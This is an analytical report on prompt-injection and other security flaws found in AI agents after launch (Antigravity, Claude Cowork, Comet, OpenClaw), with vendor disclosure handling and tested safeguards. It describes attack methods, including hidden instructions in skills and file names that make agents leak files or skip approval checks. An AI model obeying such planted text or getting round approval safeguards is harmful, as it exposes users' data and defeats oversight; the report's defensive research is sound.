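Google released its coding agent Antigravity on 18 November 2025. The AI security company Mindgard found a serious flaw the next day and reported it immediately. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) explains that Antigravity's agent follows rule files that come with a software project. A malicious project could use a rule file to make the agent copy a settings file containing a command into Antigravity's own folder. Antigravity then ran the command every time it started, even with no project open. Uninstalling and reinstalling the program did not remove the command. Mindgard's command only wrote a harmless text file, but an attacker's could have installed ransomware.

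The victim had to open the malicious project and mark it as trusted. In the Microsoft editor on which Google built Antigravity, this step gives some protection because people can decline and still do most of their work. But Antigravity's agent wouldn't run at all in an untrusted project, so anyone who wanted to use the product had to accept. Mindgard also found that the attack worked with every relevant setting at its strictest, including one meant to keep the agent away from files outside the project.

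Google closed the report after two days as a known issue, then reopened it the same day when Mindgard objected. Mindgard published on 25 November, before any fix, and Google then passed the matter to its product team.

If Google already knew about the flaw, as it said, then Mindgard discovered nothing new and Google shipped the flaw knowingly. Mindgard argues that Google's published list of known issues covered something else. The list described hostile text influencing the agent and leading to data theft or terminal commands. Mindgard's attack used a rule file that Antigravity was designed to obey, and it did not go through the terminal. The list supports Mindgard, because in it Google asked for reports of attacks that worked with automatic terminal commands switched off, as this one did.

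### Flaws that came with the code

Other flaws in Antigravity certainly predated it. Google had paid about $2.4 billion for a licence to the code of Windsurf, an AI coding program, and based Antigravity on it. Rehberger had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025 and written about some of them publicly in August. *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, reports that he checked Antigravity for them and found they were still there.

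He described five problems, at least two of them in Windsurf. In those two, hostile text in a source file made the agent read a file of passwords and keys and send the contents away without needing the user's approval. One attack sent them with a tool for fetching web pages, and the other by loading an image from an address that contained the stolen text.

Another problem came from the model. Google's Gemini models can follow instructions written in certain characters that are invisible on screen, so a programmer could check a file line by line and miss the attack. Rehberger first reported this when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and Google had not fixed it in the model. Every product built on Gemini therefore has this weakness unless its developers filter out the characters.

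Researchers began sending in reports on launch day. Google then started listing known issues publicly and said its team was working on fixes. Rehberger guesses that the launch caught Google's security team off guard, which would explain why the list appeared after the product did.

Outsiders kept finding flaws in Antigravity. OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* records one that became public in April 2026, about five months after launch. Antigravity's file-search tool did not properly check the text it received, so an attacker could use a prompt injection to escape the program's restrictions and run their own code. Google patched the flaw after researchers disclosed it. Inadequate input checking is an ordinary software mistake, but here an attacker could exploit it by getting the model to call the tool.

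### Cowork: two days, after a report in October

Cowork's case begins well before its launch, in September 2025, when Anthropic gave its Claude chatbot a feature for creating files. Anthropic warned in the documentation that hidden instructions might trick Claude into leaking data (Underhill, 2025, *Claude's File Feature Poses Security Risks*). The code that Claude wrote ran in a sandbox that could contact only a short list of internet addresses, mostly sources of software packages. The list also included Anthropic's own interface for developers.

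Rehberger found a way to use that exception. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a malicious document that makes Claude save the user's latest conversation as a file and upload it to Anthropic with a key from the attacker's account. The sandbox allows the upload because it goes to Anthropic, and the attacker collects the file from their own account. Claude often refused early versions of the attack, but complied after Rehberger added harmless lines to the code.

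Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. The ticket was closed an hour later as out of scope, on the grounds that it was a model safety issue. On 30 October, after he had published his findings, Anthropic acknowledged that such data theft was in scope and blamed a mistake in its process. SecurityWeek also covered the reversal. As a fix, Rehberger had proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

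Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026, 79 days after his report. Two days later, PromptArmor, a company that studies threats to AI products, published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Willison (2026) confirms the date in a piece with the same title. PromptArmor connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a Word file disguised as a "skill", a set of instructions that users share to teach Claude a task. Part of the file was hidden in white one-point type. When the user asked for an analysis, Cowork sent a loan document containing financial details and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking anyone for approval.

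PromptArmor demonstrated this on Haiku, a small Claude model that is easier to fool. The same upload route also worked with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most resistant model, in a different scenario, which targeted software developers. PromptArmor said it published without waiting for a fix because Anthropic had already acknowledged the risk and was telling users to look out for it.

Haste may be part of the explanation. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, Anthropic had advertised that Claude Code wrote all of Cowork in about a week and a half. But Cowork reused a code execution environment that already had the weakness, so a slower build would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to act on the October report.

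### Discoveries and repeats

Anthropic could have run the Cowork attack just before launch using only what it had already heard, because it had Rehberger's description and had accepted it as a valid report. Google probably could have done the same for the Windsurf leaks. Rehberger had sent his reports to Windsurf, but his write-ups had been public since August and Google was taking on the code they described. Google had also known for years that its own model was vulnerable to invisible characters.

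Brave's and Zenity's attacks on Comet and the flaw in Antigravity's file search were discoveries in a fuller sense. Researchers already knew about prompt injection, but someone had to work out that Comet would post a login code on Reddit, or that accepting a meeting could lead it to access the user's hard drive. The launch-day attack on Atlas was only partly a discovery. Its wording was new, but OpenAI had expected attacks of that kind and released Atlas anyway.

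This matters for the argument that developers learn about security by releasing products. Perplexity plausibly learned something from Brave and Zenity that it had not learned from its own testing. Anthropic and Google learned much less from the repeat findings, because they already had the information, or could freely have found it, before they launched. For an old flaw, the time to first finding measures only how long it took someone to try a known attack again.

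Carrying over a known flaw put users at greater risk because Cowork had more access than the earlier product. Rehberger's original attack took a chat history, but the same route in Cowork led to any folders the user had connected, and Anthropic was encouraging people to use it to tidy their desktops. An old report is therefore worth reassessing whenever an agent gains new powers, even if the developer reasonably gave it a low priority at first.

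### How much a fast break proves

A flaw found on the first day may only mean that many people were looking. If one tester has the same small chance of finding a flaw each day and needs 100 days on average, then 100 such testers working independently will find the first flaw in one day on average, and ten testers will find it in ten. Flaws were found in Atlas on the first day and in Comet after 16 days, but this may be weak evidence about which browser was safer, because Atlas came from the company behind ChatGPT and launched worldwide, while Comet at first had a small paying audience.

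Users can't take much comfort from that, because there are many attackers too. But the calculation does show that "one day" is not a measure of the effort a single attacker would need.

Publicity draws researchers to some products and to some kinds of result. Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* lists coverage of Brave's work by TechCrunch, NBC News, Ars Technica, CNET and others. Such coverage gives other researchers a strong incentive to be quick. The timing of a report can also lead people to associate it with the wrong product. According to Nolan, Brave published its screenshot findings hours after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser. The findings concerned Comet, and the post did not mention Atlas, but Fortune and Futurism both discussed it in articles about Atlas. Brave may well have chosen the date before the launch.

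Most of those who found the flaws also had something to sell. Brave was developing a competing agent for a browser with nearly 100 million users. LayerX sells browser security, and Mindgard credits its own technology with helping to find the Antigravity flaw. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* describes the Comet attack, then immediately promotes the company's protection software and invites readers to book a demonstration. Trail of Bits had the opposite interest, since it was working for Perplexity and published Perplexity's praise.

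Such interests affect which products people attack and how alarming they make the results sound. They have less influence on whether an attack works, because other people can often check. Perplexity reproduced Zenity's attack and also issued fixes for Brave's. Anthropic accepted that the kind of data theft used in the Cowork attack belonged in its security programme, and The Register repeated the "Trust No AI" test. LayerX's memory attack has no such support, so it does not yet count as a confirmed flaw in Atlas.

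### Launches that stayed quiet

A fair estimate of the usual time to first finding would have to include launches where researchers looked hard and found nothing, but there is little record of them because few people publish failed attempts. An absence of public reports also doesn't mean that nobody has found a flaw. Brave published a serious flaw in Comet 42 days after launch, and both Brave and Perplexity had known about it for most of that time.

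A lack of reported flaws early on would be even weaker evidence of security for a limited pilot, such as Anthropic's first release of Claude for Chrome, because fewer outsiders had access.

Tests that try the same attack on a fixed list of products are more informative, because they also record the attacks that fail. In the University of Washington's same-origin test, three of the seven browsers resisted the attack. In LayerX's phishing tests, a browser called Dia did about as well as Chrome, while Comet and another AI browser, Genspark, stopped only 7% of attacks. Neither result shows how long it took to find a product's first flaw, and a product that resists one attack may still have other flaws.

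### Demonstrations and victims

All of these cases are demonstrations, and none of the published reports identifies a person who lost money or data. PromptArmor's attack required the victim to upload a stranger's document, Mindgard's required them to open a stranger's project, and Zenity's required them only to accept a meeting. Zenity's attack is the most worrying for ordinary users, because people often accept meetings and an attacker can send an invitation unasked.

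Databases can record a demonstration as if it were an attack on real people. An AI-written entry in the OECD monitor classed the Antigravity file-search flaw as an "incident", the monitor's category for harm that has happened. The entry's summary mentions no victim, only a vulnerability that researchers discovered and Google patched.

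## OpenClaw and the months of discovery after release

The date of the first finding is weak evidence of how many flaws remain. OpenClaw, a free assistant that people run on their own computers, provides a longer record because its developers published advisories for several hundred flaws, starting at the end of January 2026.

A user installs OpenClaw on a laptop or a rented server, connects it to a language model such as Claude or GPT, and sends it requests through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging app. Its central program, the gateway, passes messages between these apps, the model, and the tools that run commands, control a browser or read mail. Users can add skills, which are folders of instructions written by other people, from a public registry called ClawHub.

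### No company behind the code

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 as a weekend project. He later called it Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic complained about the similarity to "Claude", and settled on OpenClaw a few days later. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that it then gained 60,000 stars in four days on the code-sharing site GitHub, and by 3 March had more than any other software project there. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. The University of Hong Kong's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* (2026) estimated 300,000 to 400,000 users on 3 February from download counts, though one person can download a program many times.

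Perplexity, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had security staff when they launched their agents. Steinberger was OpenClaw's only maintainer until January. Li and colleagues report that even after other contributors joined, the project had no security response team and did not require anyone to review a skill before it went on ClawHub. In February Steinberger took a job at OpenAI and announced that a foundation would look after the project.

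OpenClaw's developer was open about the risks. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes him as writing "Most non-techies should not install this", and the installer also displayed warnings. But he had no security team to attack the code before release, so nearly all of the search for vulnerabilities was done by outsiders afterwards.

### 602 advisories by mid-May

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April, in three waves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, retrieved the project's published advisories from GitHub a month later and found 602. The last row of the table is approximate because it is the difference between these two totals.

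| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Running total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 223 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 470 | 5.4 |
| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 602 | 4.4 |

Suwansathit and colleagues also analysed an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories from February. Judging by their counts for each wave, the snapshot must date from the second half of the month. The first wave of advisories came from a coordinated audit, and the second began while the developers were still merging the fixes for the first.

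A later count of OpenClaw advisories can't be compared with the May figure to show whether discovery slowed. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 629 advisories on 23 September, only 27 more than in May. The May figure counts advisories published on the project's own GitHub page, while the September figure counts only entries in GitHub's central database that GitHub staff have checked and matched to the affected versions of a package. That database can omit advisories a project has published, and it also includes flaws from other sources.

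Other trackers apply even stricter rules. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed a little over 100 OpenClaw advisories by April, when the project's own page had more than 400. Discovery continued after May. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), dated 2 July, describes a flaw that could send the gateway's credentials to an address chosen by the model.

### Mostly ordinary faults

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw.

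| Part | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may give orders | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging connections | Receive requests from WhatsApp, Slack and similar apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command filter | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools | Handle files, the browser and system commands | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | Confines what the agent runs | 39 | 8.3% |
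| Skills and plug-ins | Load add-ons by other people | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of these faults would be familiar to any programmer. An OpenClaw owner could list the people allowed to give the agent orders, but several of the messaging connections accepted a matching display name in place of a matching permanent account number. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, anyone could rename themselves "alice" and pass as the Alice on the list. Thirteen advisories record versions of this mistake on different apps. The developers had written an automated test for the Telegram version, but it passed because it checked only that matching by username worked, not whether it was safe.

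The command filter judged a command by its text, but the computer may interpret that text differently from the filter. For instance, the filter blocked a dangerous option under its full name but allowed an abbreviation that the program treated as identical.

Zhang and colleagues collected 602 advisories and could recover usable vulnerable code for 446 of them. The most common fault was a way to bypass a permission check (77), followed by access to files outside the permitted folder (31) and command injection (30), in which an attacker's text runs as a command. About a third of the 446 were of high or critical severity. Zhang and colleagues describe these as ordinary software faults in a program with unusual authority, since the agent has access to the owner's files, passwords and command line.

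Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text that reaches the model, where prompt injection happens. In one of them, OpenClaw copied the description of a Slack channel into the model's standing instructions, so anyone who could edit the description could give the model instructions with the owner's authority.

The 2.3% figure understates the danger from injection. Advisories record flaws the project can fix in its own code, but the tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text comes from the model, which another company supplies. Injection can also let an attacker exploit an ordinary flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues trace a chain in which a manipulated agent connects to the attacker's server and reveals the gateway's login token. The attacker then uses the token to rewrite the list of approved commands. The advisories for such a chain are classified under the gateway rather than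 injection.

According to the July advisory, OpenClaw treats installed plug-ins and logged-in operators as trusted unless they cross some separate security boundary. By the project's definition, then, a harmful plug-in that used only its normal powers would not count as a flaw.

Standard tools might have caught a fair number of the ordinary faults before release, which can't be said of most prompt injections. Zhang and colleagues ran two widely used code scanners on the vulnerable code behind 217 advisories. Together the scanners caught 31%, on a generous measure that counted any warning in a file the fix later changed. Adding rules based on earlier OpenClaw flaws raised one scanner's figure from 22% to 67% and the other's from 14% to 75%, but nobody could have written those rules before the first flaws came to light. The rules also raised many false alarms. When the researchers checked 50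 warnings about the current code by hand, only six were real.

### One link to take over the agent

The best-known flaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker steal an owner's login token without prompt injection. Owners control OpenClaw through a web page that stores this token. The page accepted a new gateway address from the link that opened it, then connected to that address and sent the token without the owner's confirmation. An attacker only had to get the owner to open a link containing the address of the attacker's server.

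Most people ran OpenClaw on their own machine, where an outsider with a stolen token could not reach it directly. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes a second flaw that let an attacker reach it through the victim's browser. The gateway did not check which website a connection came from, so a malicious page could use the browser to connect to it. The token also allowed its holder to change security settings. The attacker could use it to turn off requests for the owner's approval, move the agent out of its sandbox and run any command on the computer.

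depthfirst, a security company, had found the first flaw with an automated audit of the public code. Version 2026.1.29 closed it by making the page ask the owner to confirm any new gateway. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives 30 January as the release date. depthfirst published a full account on 1 February, with a link to the project's own advisory, which was already out. GitHub added its reviewed entry to the central database the next day, as OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) records. An owner who had missed the update therefore had about two days before working attack steps were public.

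On 3 February the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted only a proof of concept in MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). A day later, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported no confirmed widespread exploitation. These reports are mildly reassuring, but OSV lists every earlier version as affected, and a person whose token leaked in December would have had little reason to notice.

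The fix arrived about 66 days after the first release, but hardly anyone was looking at OpenClaw until late January.

### Installations open to the internet

OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Many owners wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a server and put the control page on the public internet. Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, explains how they got past the safeguards. Some placed a relay program in front of OpenClaw, which made every visitor look like a local user and could leave the page with no login. Others turned on a setting called "allowInsecureAuth". OpenClaw still required a password or token, but accepted the single letter "a".

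MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that documents attacks on AI systems, reports that on 25 January a researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages. The researcher could read the credentials for connected apps and, by typing requests into the chat, gain full control of the container the agent ran in.

How many such installations were there? Published figures run from about 20,000 to half a million, mostly because people counted different things.

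Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 installations found online on 31 January. Censys, which scans the internet, searched for control pages with either of the project's two earlier names in the title, so it would have missed any that already used the new name. Bitsight found more than 30,000 installations by scanning OpenClaw's usual port daily from 27 January to 8 February. That total is cumulative, so it includes installations that people had since switched off, but it leaves out any that used a different port.

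The security company SecurityScorecard first reported 40,214 installations on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. In *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, Constantinescu (2026) then reported more than 135,000 and noted the sharp jump from counts reported the same day. The jump seems more likely to come from the scan catching up, or from a change in what it matched, than from tens of thousands of new installations that day. The security vendor Penligent relays a later count of more than 220,000 from a live dashboard.

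The largest figure, "almost half a million", has the weakest basis. Claw Times reports that it came from a Censys search that Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a network security company, ran during an interview with VentureBeat at the RSAC 2026 conference, and that the figure a week earlier was 230,000. Yet longform.social gives a Censys count of only 63,070 live installations on 31 March, made by identifying the application itself. It presents this as a 53% fall from SecurityScorecard's 135,000, but the two companies used different methods, so their counts can't establish a fall. "Tens of thousands" is about the most that the better-described counts support.

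Censys found that most of the exposed pages it could see still required a token. But SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the installations it observed as vulnerable, and requiring a token is poor protection against a flaw that leaks tokens.

### Malware in the add-on registry

ClawHub published strangers' skills without review, so attackers could use it without finding a flaw. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) covers more than 230 malicious skills that appeared on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The attackers disguised them as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media, and used the documentation to direct users to install a companion program. This program was malware that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency keys and cloud credentials.

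Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed a skill that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool but had no financial functions. According to its instructions, the user had to install another program first. OpenClaw gave this text the same authority as the owner's instructions, and the agent relayed the message to the owner, who had some reason to trust it. The malware was on other websites, so a scan of the skill's files would have found nothing executable.

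Researchers at Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 (12%) malicious. According to Li and colleagues, the total reached 1,184 as the investigation widened. These counts don't measure how many users were harmed, since some of the skills may never have been installed. But whoever uploaded them was trying to rob real users, so this was exploitation, unlike the demonstrations against Comet, Atlas, Antigravity and Cowork.

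Researchers seem to have had little or no lead over attackers. In late January, 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported a hacker's demonstration of an attack through the skill store. The first malicious skills in ThaiCERT's account date from the same week, four days before the first of the 470 advisories. The developers acknowledged that they could not review submissions fast enough and left users to check skills for themselves.

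### More flaws or more searching

OpenClaw was public for 68 days before security advisories began, and 73 then appeared in 17 days. The code was changing quickly, but it can hardly have acquired all those flaws in that time. Most of the early rise must have come from people starting to look for flaws and the project starting to publish what they found.

People were finding more flaws in other software too. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories across all projects in 2026 up to 23 September, while each of the three previous years had between 3,376 and 3,693. OpenClaw accounts for only 6% of the 2026 total. Automated audits like depthfirst's may explain some of the increase, though hastily written code could also produce such an increase.

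Even so, OpenClaw is an outlier. Its 629 entries are the most of any project in a database that goes back to 2017. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, is second with 421.

Some of the 602 advisories report the same mistake in different places, so there are fewer independent errors than advisories. The thirteen advisories about names that users can change share a single cause, and Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all of them. A researcher who finds such a mistake in the Telegram connection will naturally look for it in the Discord connection next.

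New code must have contributed too. OpenClaw had more than 1,800 contributors by late April, and every new feature gave researchers something else to attack. Separating the two explanations properly would require knowing when each flaw entered the code. If most of the flaws published in May already existed in January, searching explains the curve. Duplicate reports would also help. Another person reported the one-click flaw independently of depthfirst, and if such duplicates became more common, that would suggest few easy flaws were left.

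The rate of new advisories after February seems more informative than the total. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks kept succeeding partly because nobody repaired the models while it ran. OpenClaw's developers made repairs throughout, yet still published more than four advisories a day between mid-April and mid-May. Either a large stock of old flaws remained or new ones were appearing nearly as fast as the developers removed them. A user in May had no particular reason to prefer either.

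### Fast fixes and slow updates

Openness did help with repair. depthfirst could audit the code without asking permission, and the project released a fix before the details were public. Zhang and colleagues traced 472 of the 602 advisories to the code changes that fixed them, so outsiders could check those repairs. Nobody outside OpenAI and LayerX can do the same for the disputed memory attack on ChatGPT. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined 180 concrete security issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page and found 137 closed, although developers sometimes close an issue without fixing anything.

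Attackers can read the code and the fixes too. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy installation and recorded the first probes within minutes. Some intruders ignored the AI and attacked the gateway with commands that matched the source code. They tried to make the gateway return to its behaviour before a fix.

That matters because a published fix protects only the people who install it. Techzine reported that most of the installations researchers had identified were running versions older than the 29 January release, which fixed the one-click flaw and two other serious ones. When OpenAI retrained its model to resist a new class of injection, it could give the new version to every Atlas user. Claw Times points out that OpenClaw has no central way to do this, so each owner has to update their own copy.

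Owners also had to work out for themselves how to run the agent safely. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 pieces of protective advice from Reddit discussions, such as isolating the agent from other systems, restricting its access and inspecting skills before installing them. A company's security team would settle much of this before launch and build it into the default settings, whereas even good advice on Reddit reaches only people who look for it.

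A fair defence of Steinberger's conduct in January is that OpenClaw was free, he had told most people not to use it, and those who ignored him chose the risk. This defence became less relevant as companies turned his project into products for the people he had warned off. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five such products, from Tencent, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Volcano Engine. MiniMax's version takes ten seconds to set up and requires no technical skill.

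All six versions showed substantial risk in 205 tests of harmful tasks, so a company's name on the product did not mean it was safe. Attempts to map out a system and find its sensitive data succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, and Tencent's version complied with 86% of the attempts to obtain credentials. The percentages for individual categories are rough, because the 13 categories averaged only 16 tests each. The versions also ran on different models, which makes them hard to rank.

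In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. Around the same time, local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around it. The restrictions covered institutions, so private users still had to judge the risk themselves.

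OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August, with quicker installation, a redesigned interface and sessions that several people could share. The Register's review found that the sandbox was still off by default and that OpenClaw stored passwords and access keys unencrypted. The shared sessions also had no network or file-system barriers. By April the project had published 39 advisories about flaws in the sandbox, but the fixes don't help owners who never turn it on. Steinberger had advised non-technical people not to install OpenClaw. The new release made it easier for them to install, and they are probably the least likely to turn the sandbox on.

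## How reported flaws are handled and repaired

OpenClaw's developers worked in public, so anyone could follow a flaw from report to fix. Most companies handle reports privately. A researcher describes an attack, and in a step called triage, staff decide whether it works, how serious it is and whether it is the company's responsibility. If they accept the report, engineers repair the flaw, someone repeats the attack to check that it now fails, and the company or the researcher publishes the details. Releasing an agent works as a security test only to the extent that reports lead to repairs, and a report can stall at any of these steps, leaving users exposed to a flaw the company has been told about.

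### Who accepts reports

Some researchers can't find anywhere to report a flaw. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, chosen from lists kept by the market analyst Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), not even an email address. Another 40% paid for valid reports through bug bounty programmes, 16% had a policy for accepting reports but didn't pay for them, and the rest gave only a contact address.

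Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often their policies listed some common kinds of flaw as eligible or excluded. Jailbreaking is when a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, and a hallucination is a false statement the model makes up.

| Kind of flaw | Eligible | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
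| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the companies were clearly more willing to accept flaws defined by their result than flaws defined by how someone tricked the model. The same attack can often be described either way, so a researcher whose prompt injection steals email would probably do better to report it as data theft.

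A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports about it. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had such a policy but patched an injection flaw that let attackers run code. Companies that make their own models were better prepared than the rest, and only 8% of them had no reporting channel. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic were among nine companies that encouraged reports about AI. But many products run on another company's model, and someone who finds a flaw may not know which company to tell.

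Piao and colleagues also collected the companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies wanted more evidence of harm, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, and five objected that finders could not reproduce it reliably. OpenAI argued that model safety problems did not suit a bounty because they were not separate flaws that "can be fixed directly". This is partly reasonable, since a bounty pays for each flaw, and a company that paid for every rewording of one injection would spend a lot to learn little. But OpenAI is also conceding that it sells a product with flaws it can't directly fix. Piao and colleagues compare this with the old software industry's habit, which the security engineer Ross Anderson described as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".

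### What OpenAI's bounty covers now

Those policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has since changed its position. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. Researchers previously needed an invitation, according to heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security*. The programme covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. It still excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers only in occasional private programmes on particular dangers.

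The safety and security teams can pass reports to each other. This should prevent mistakes like the one Anthropic made in October 2025, when it closed Rehberger's report on stolen files as a safety matter outside its security programme.

OpenAI accepts an injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. This threshold makes triage easier, because staff can quickly reproduce the attack, but it is a poor measure of danger. If 1,000 people's agents read an email that works one time in ten, the attacker can expect about 100 successes. A partial repair can also make an attack ineligible. If OpenAI retrains a model and an attack's success rate falls from 60% to 40%, the attack no longer qualifies for the programme, even though it still often works.

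### "Intended behaviour"

A company can also accept that an attack works and still refuse to fix the flaw. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents for weaknesses that an attacker could combine. In five of the agents, they ran commands of their choice on the user's computer without the user's approval. In one case, a hostile web page made the agent edit a settings file so that commands no longer needed approval, and then run a command.

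Lee and colleagues list 15 issues that they reported to the agents' vendors. By September 2025 the vendors had fixed two, which both received CVE numbers. In each case, the agent misread the text of a command, which let an attacker insert another. The list marks three more issues as duplicates of earlier reports (the accompanying text says two), and at least one of these had already led to a patch. For the other ten, the list records only that the vendors had been told.

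The list omits other issues that vendors called intended behaviour and declined to fix, so it makes the vendors look more responsive than they were. They mainly argued that the user starts the attack, for example by asking the agent to look something up on a page that turns out to be hostile. Lee and colleagues reply that searching the web and copying other people's projects are normal uses of a coding agent.

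The vendors' position comes from conventional software, where someone who runs a stranger's program is responsible for the result. This is fair when a user opens a stranger's project and marks it as trusted, although Google's Antigravity gave users little choice about doing so. It is much less convincing for a web page, because people have long been able to read one without giving its author control of their computer.

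Triage can also miss an attack when staff judge each weakness separately. One of the eight agents could read files anywhere on the computer and fetch web pages, both without asking permission. Together, these abilities let an attacker read a private file and send its contents out in a web address. A vendor could honestly call each ability an intended convenience and never consider the attack that combines them.

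### Acknowledged but unrepaired

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested 63 applications that use a language model to manage email. Most injections order the agent to do something. In controlled tests, standard attacks of this kind succeeded in 5% to 8% of attempts. The researchers' own attack was an email that imitated a technical fault in the mail system, so that forwarding or deleting messages looked like part of the repair. It succeeded in 353 of 480 attempts (74%). They then hijacked all 63 applications with each of six models, needing fewer than two attempts on average. They used their own accounts and invented data.

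Wu and colleagues notified 67 vendors, the makers of the 63 applications and of four frameworks (toolkits for building agents). All four framework makers and 18 of the application makers acknowledged the risk, and the reports led to 16 CVE numbers. But in a version of the paper revised since August 2026, Wu and colleagues say the flaws that received those numbers were still unrepaired at publication.

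They withhold the CVE numbers so that attackers can't use them to find vulnerable products. This is a reasonable precaution, but it also stops users from learning whether their email assistant is affected. A CVE number normally helps people decide what to update, but in these cases there was no update to install. Counting CVE numbers or acknowledgements would therefore overstate how well release works as a test. Anthropic had likewise accepted the file-theft report before it launched Cowork with the same weakness.

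### Patching the code

A company that decides to act can patch the agent's ordinary code, put a safeguard around the model, or retrain the model. These options differ in how much protection they give and in who can carry them out.

A code patch removes something the software could previously do. Perplexity eventually stopped Comet from opening local files, and no wording in a calendar invitation can override that rule. Similarly, once a coding agent parses commands correctly, an attacker can't exploit the old parsing error, however persuasive the injected text. Engineers can still get a patch wrong, as Brave found when it retested Comet, but they can then look for the case they missed.

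Many prompt injections can't be fixed by removing the ability that the attacker misuses, because the agent needs it. An email assistant, for example, has to be able to send email.

### Safeguards around the model

A safeguard is meant to limit what reaches the model or what the model can do, without changing the model itself. Wu and colleagues tested their attack against several published safeguards and one of their own. Each result in the table covers 480 attempts, 80 on each of six models.

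| Safeguard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| General warnings or markings around untrusted text | 71.3% to 72.9% |
| Instruction to distrust claims about the mailbox | 60.6% |
| Language model that screens emails for attacks | 69.6% to 71.0% |
| Check that each action fits the user's task | 37.5% |
| Limits on which tools the agent may use | 26.7% |
| Check of the email's claims with the mail server, and of the action against the user's request | 0% |

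Warnings did little because the same model still had to decide whether the email's claims were true. Similarly, the screening models could detect that an email mentioned a full mailbox, but not whether the mailbox was full.

Lee and colleagues found that an attacker could bypass a safeguard in one coding agent, which let its model decide whether a command needed the user's approval. The researchers put an instruction in a file name. The model read it while listing the project's contents and marked the command as not needing approval. Filters based on fixed rules don't have this weakness, but they catch only the patterns that someone thought to include.

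The safeguard that stopped every attempt instead checks the mail server's records for the supposed fault and blocks the action if they contradict the email. If the fault is real, it still checks that the action and the recipient fit what the user asked for, since a full mailbox doesn't justify sending private messages to a stranger. But Wu and colleagues designed this safeguard against their own attack. It blocks that attack very well but doesn't make the model any harder to mislead. If an email claimed that a colleague urgently needed a file, the mail server's records couldn't show whether that was true, and only the check against the user's request would remain.

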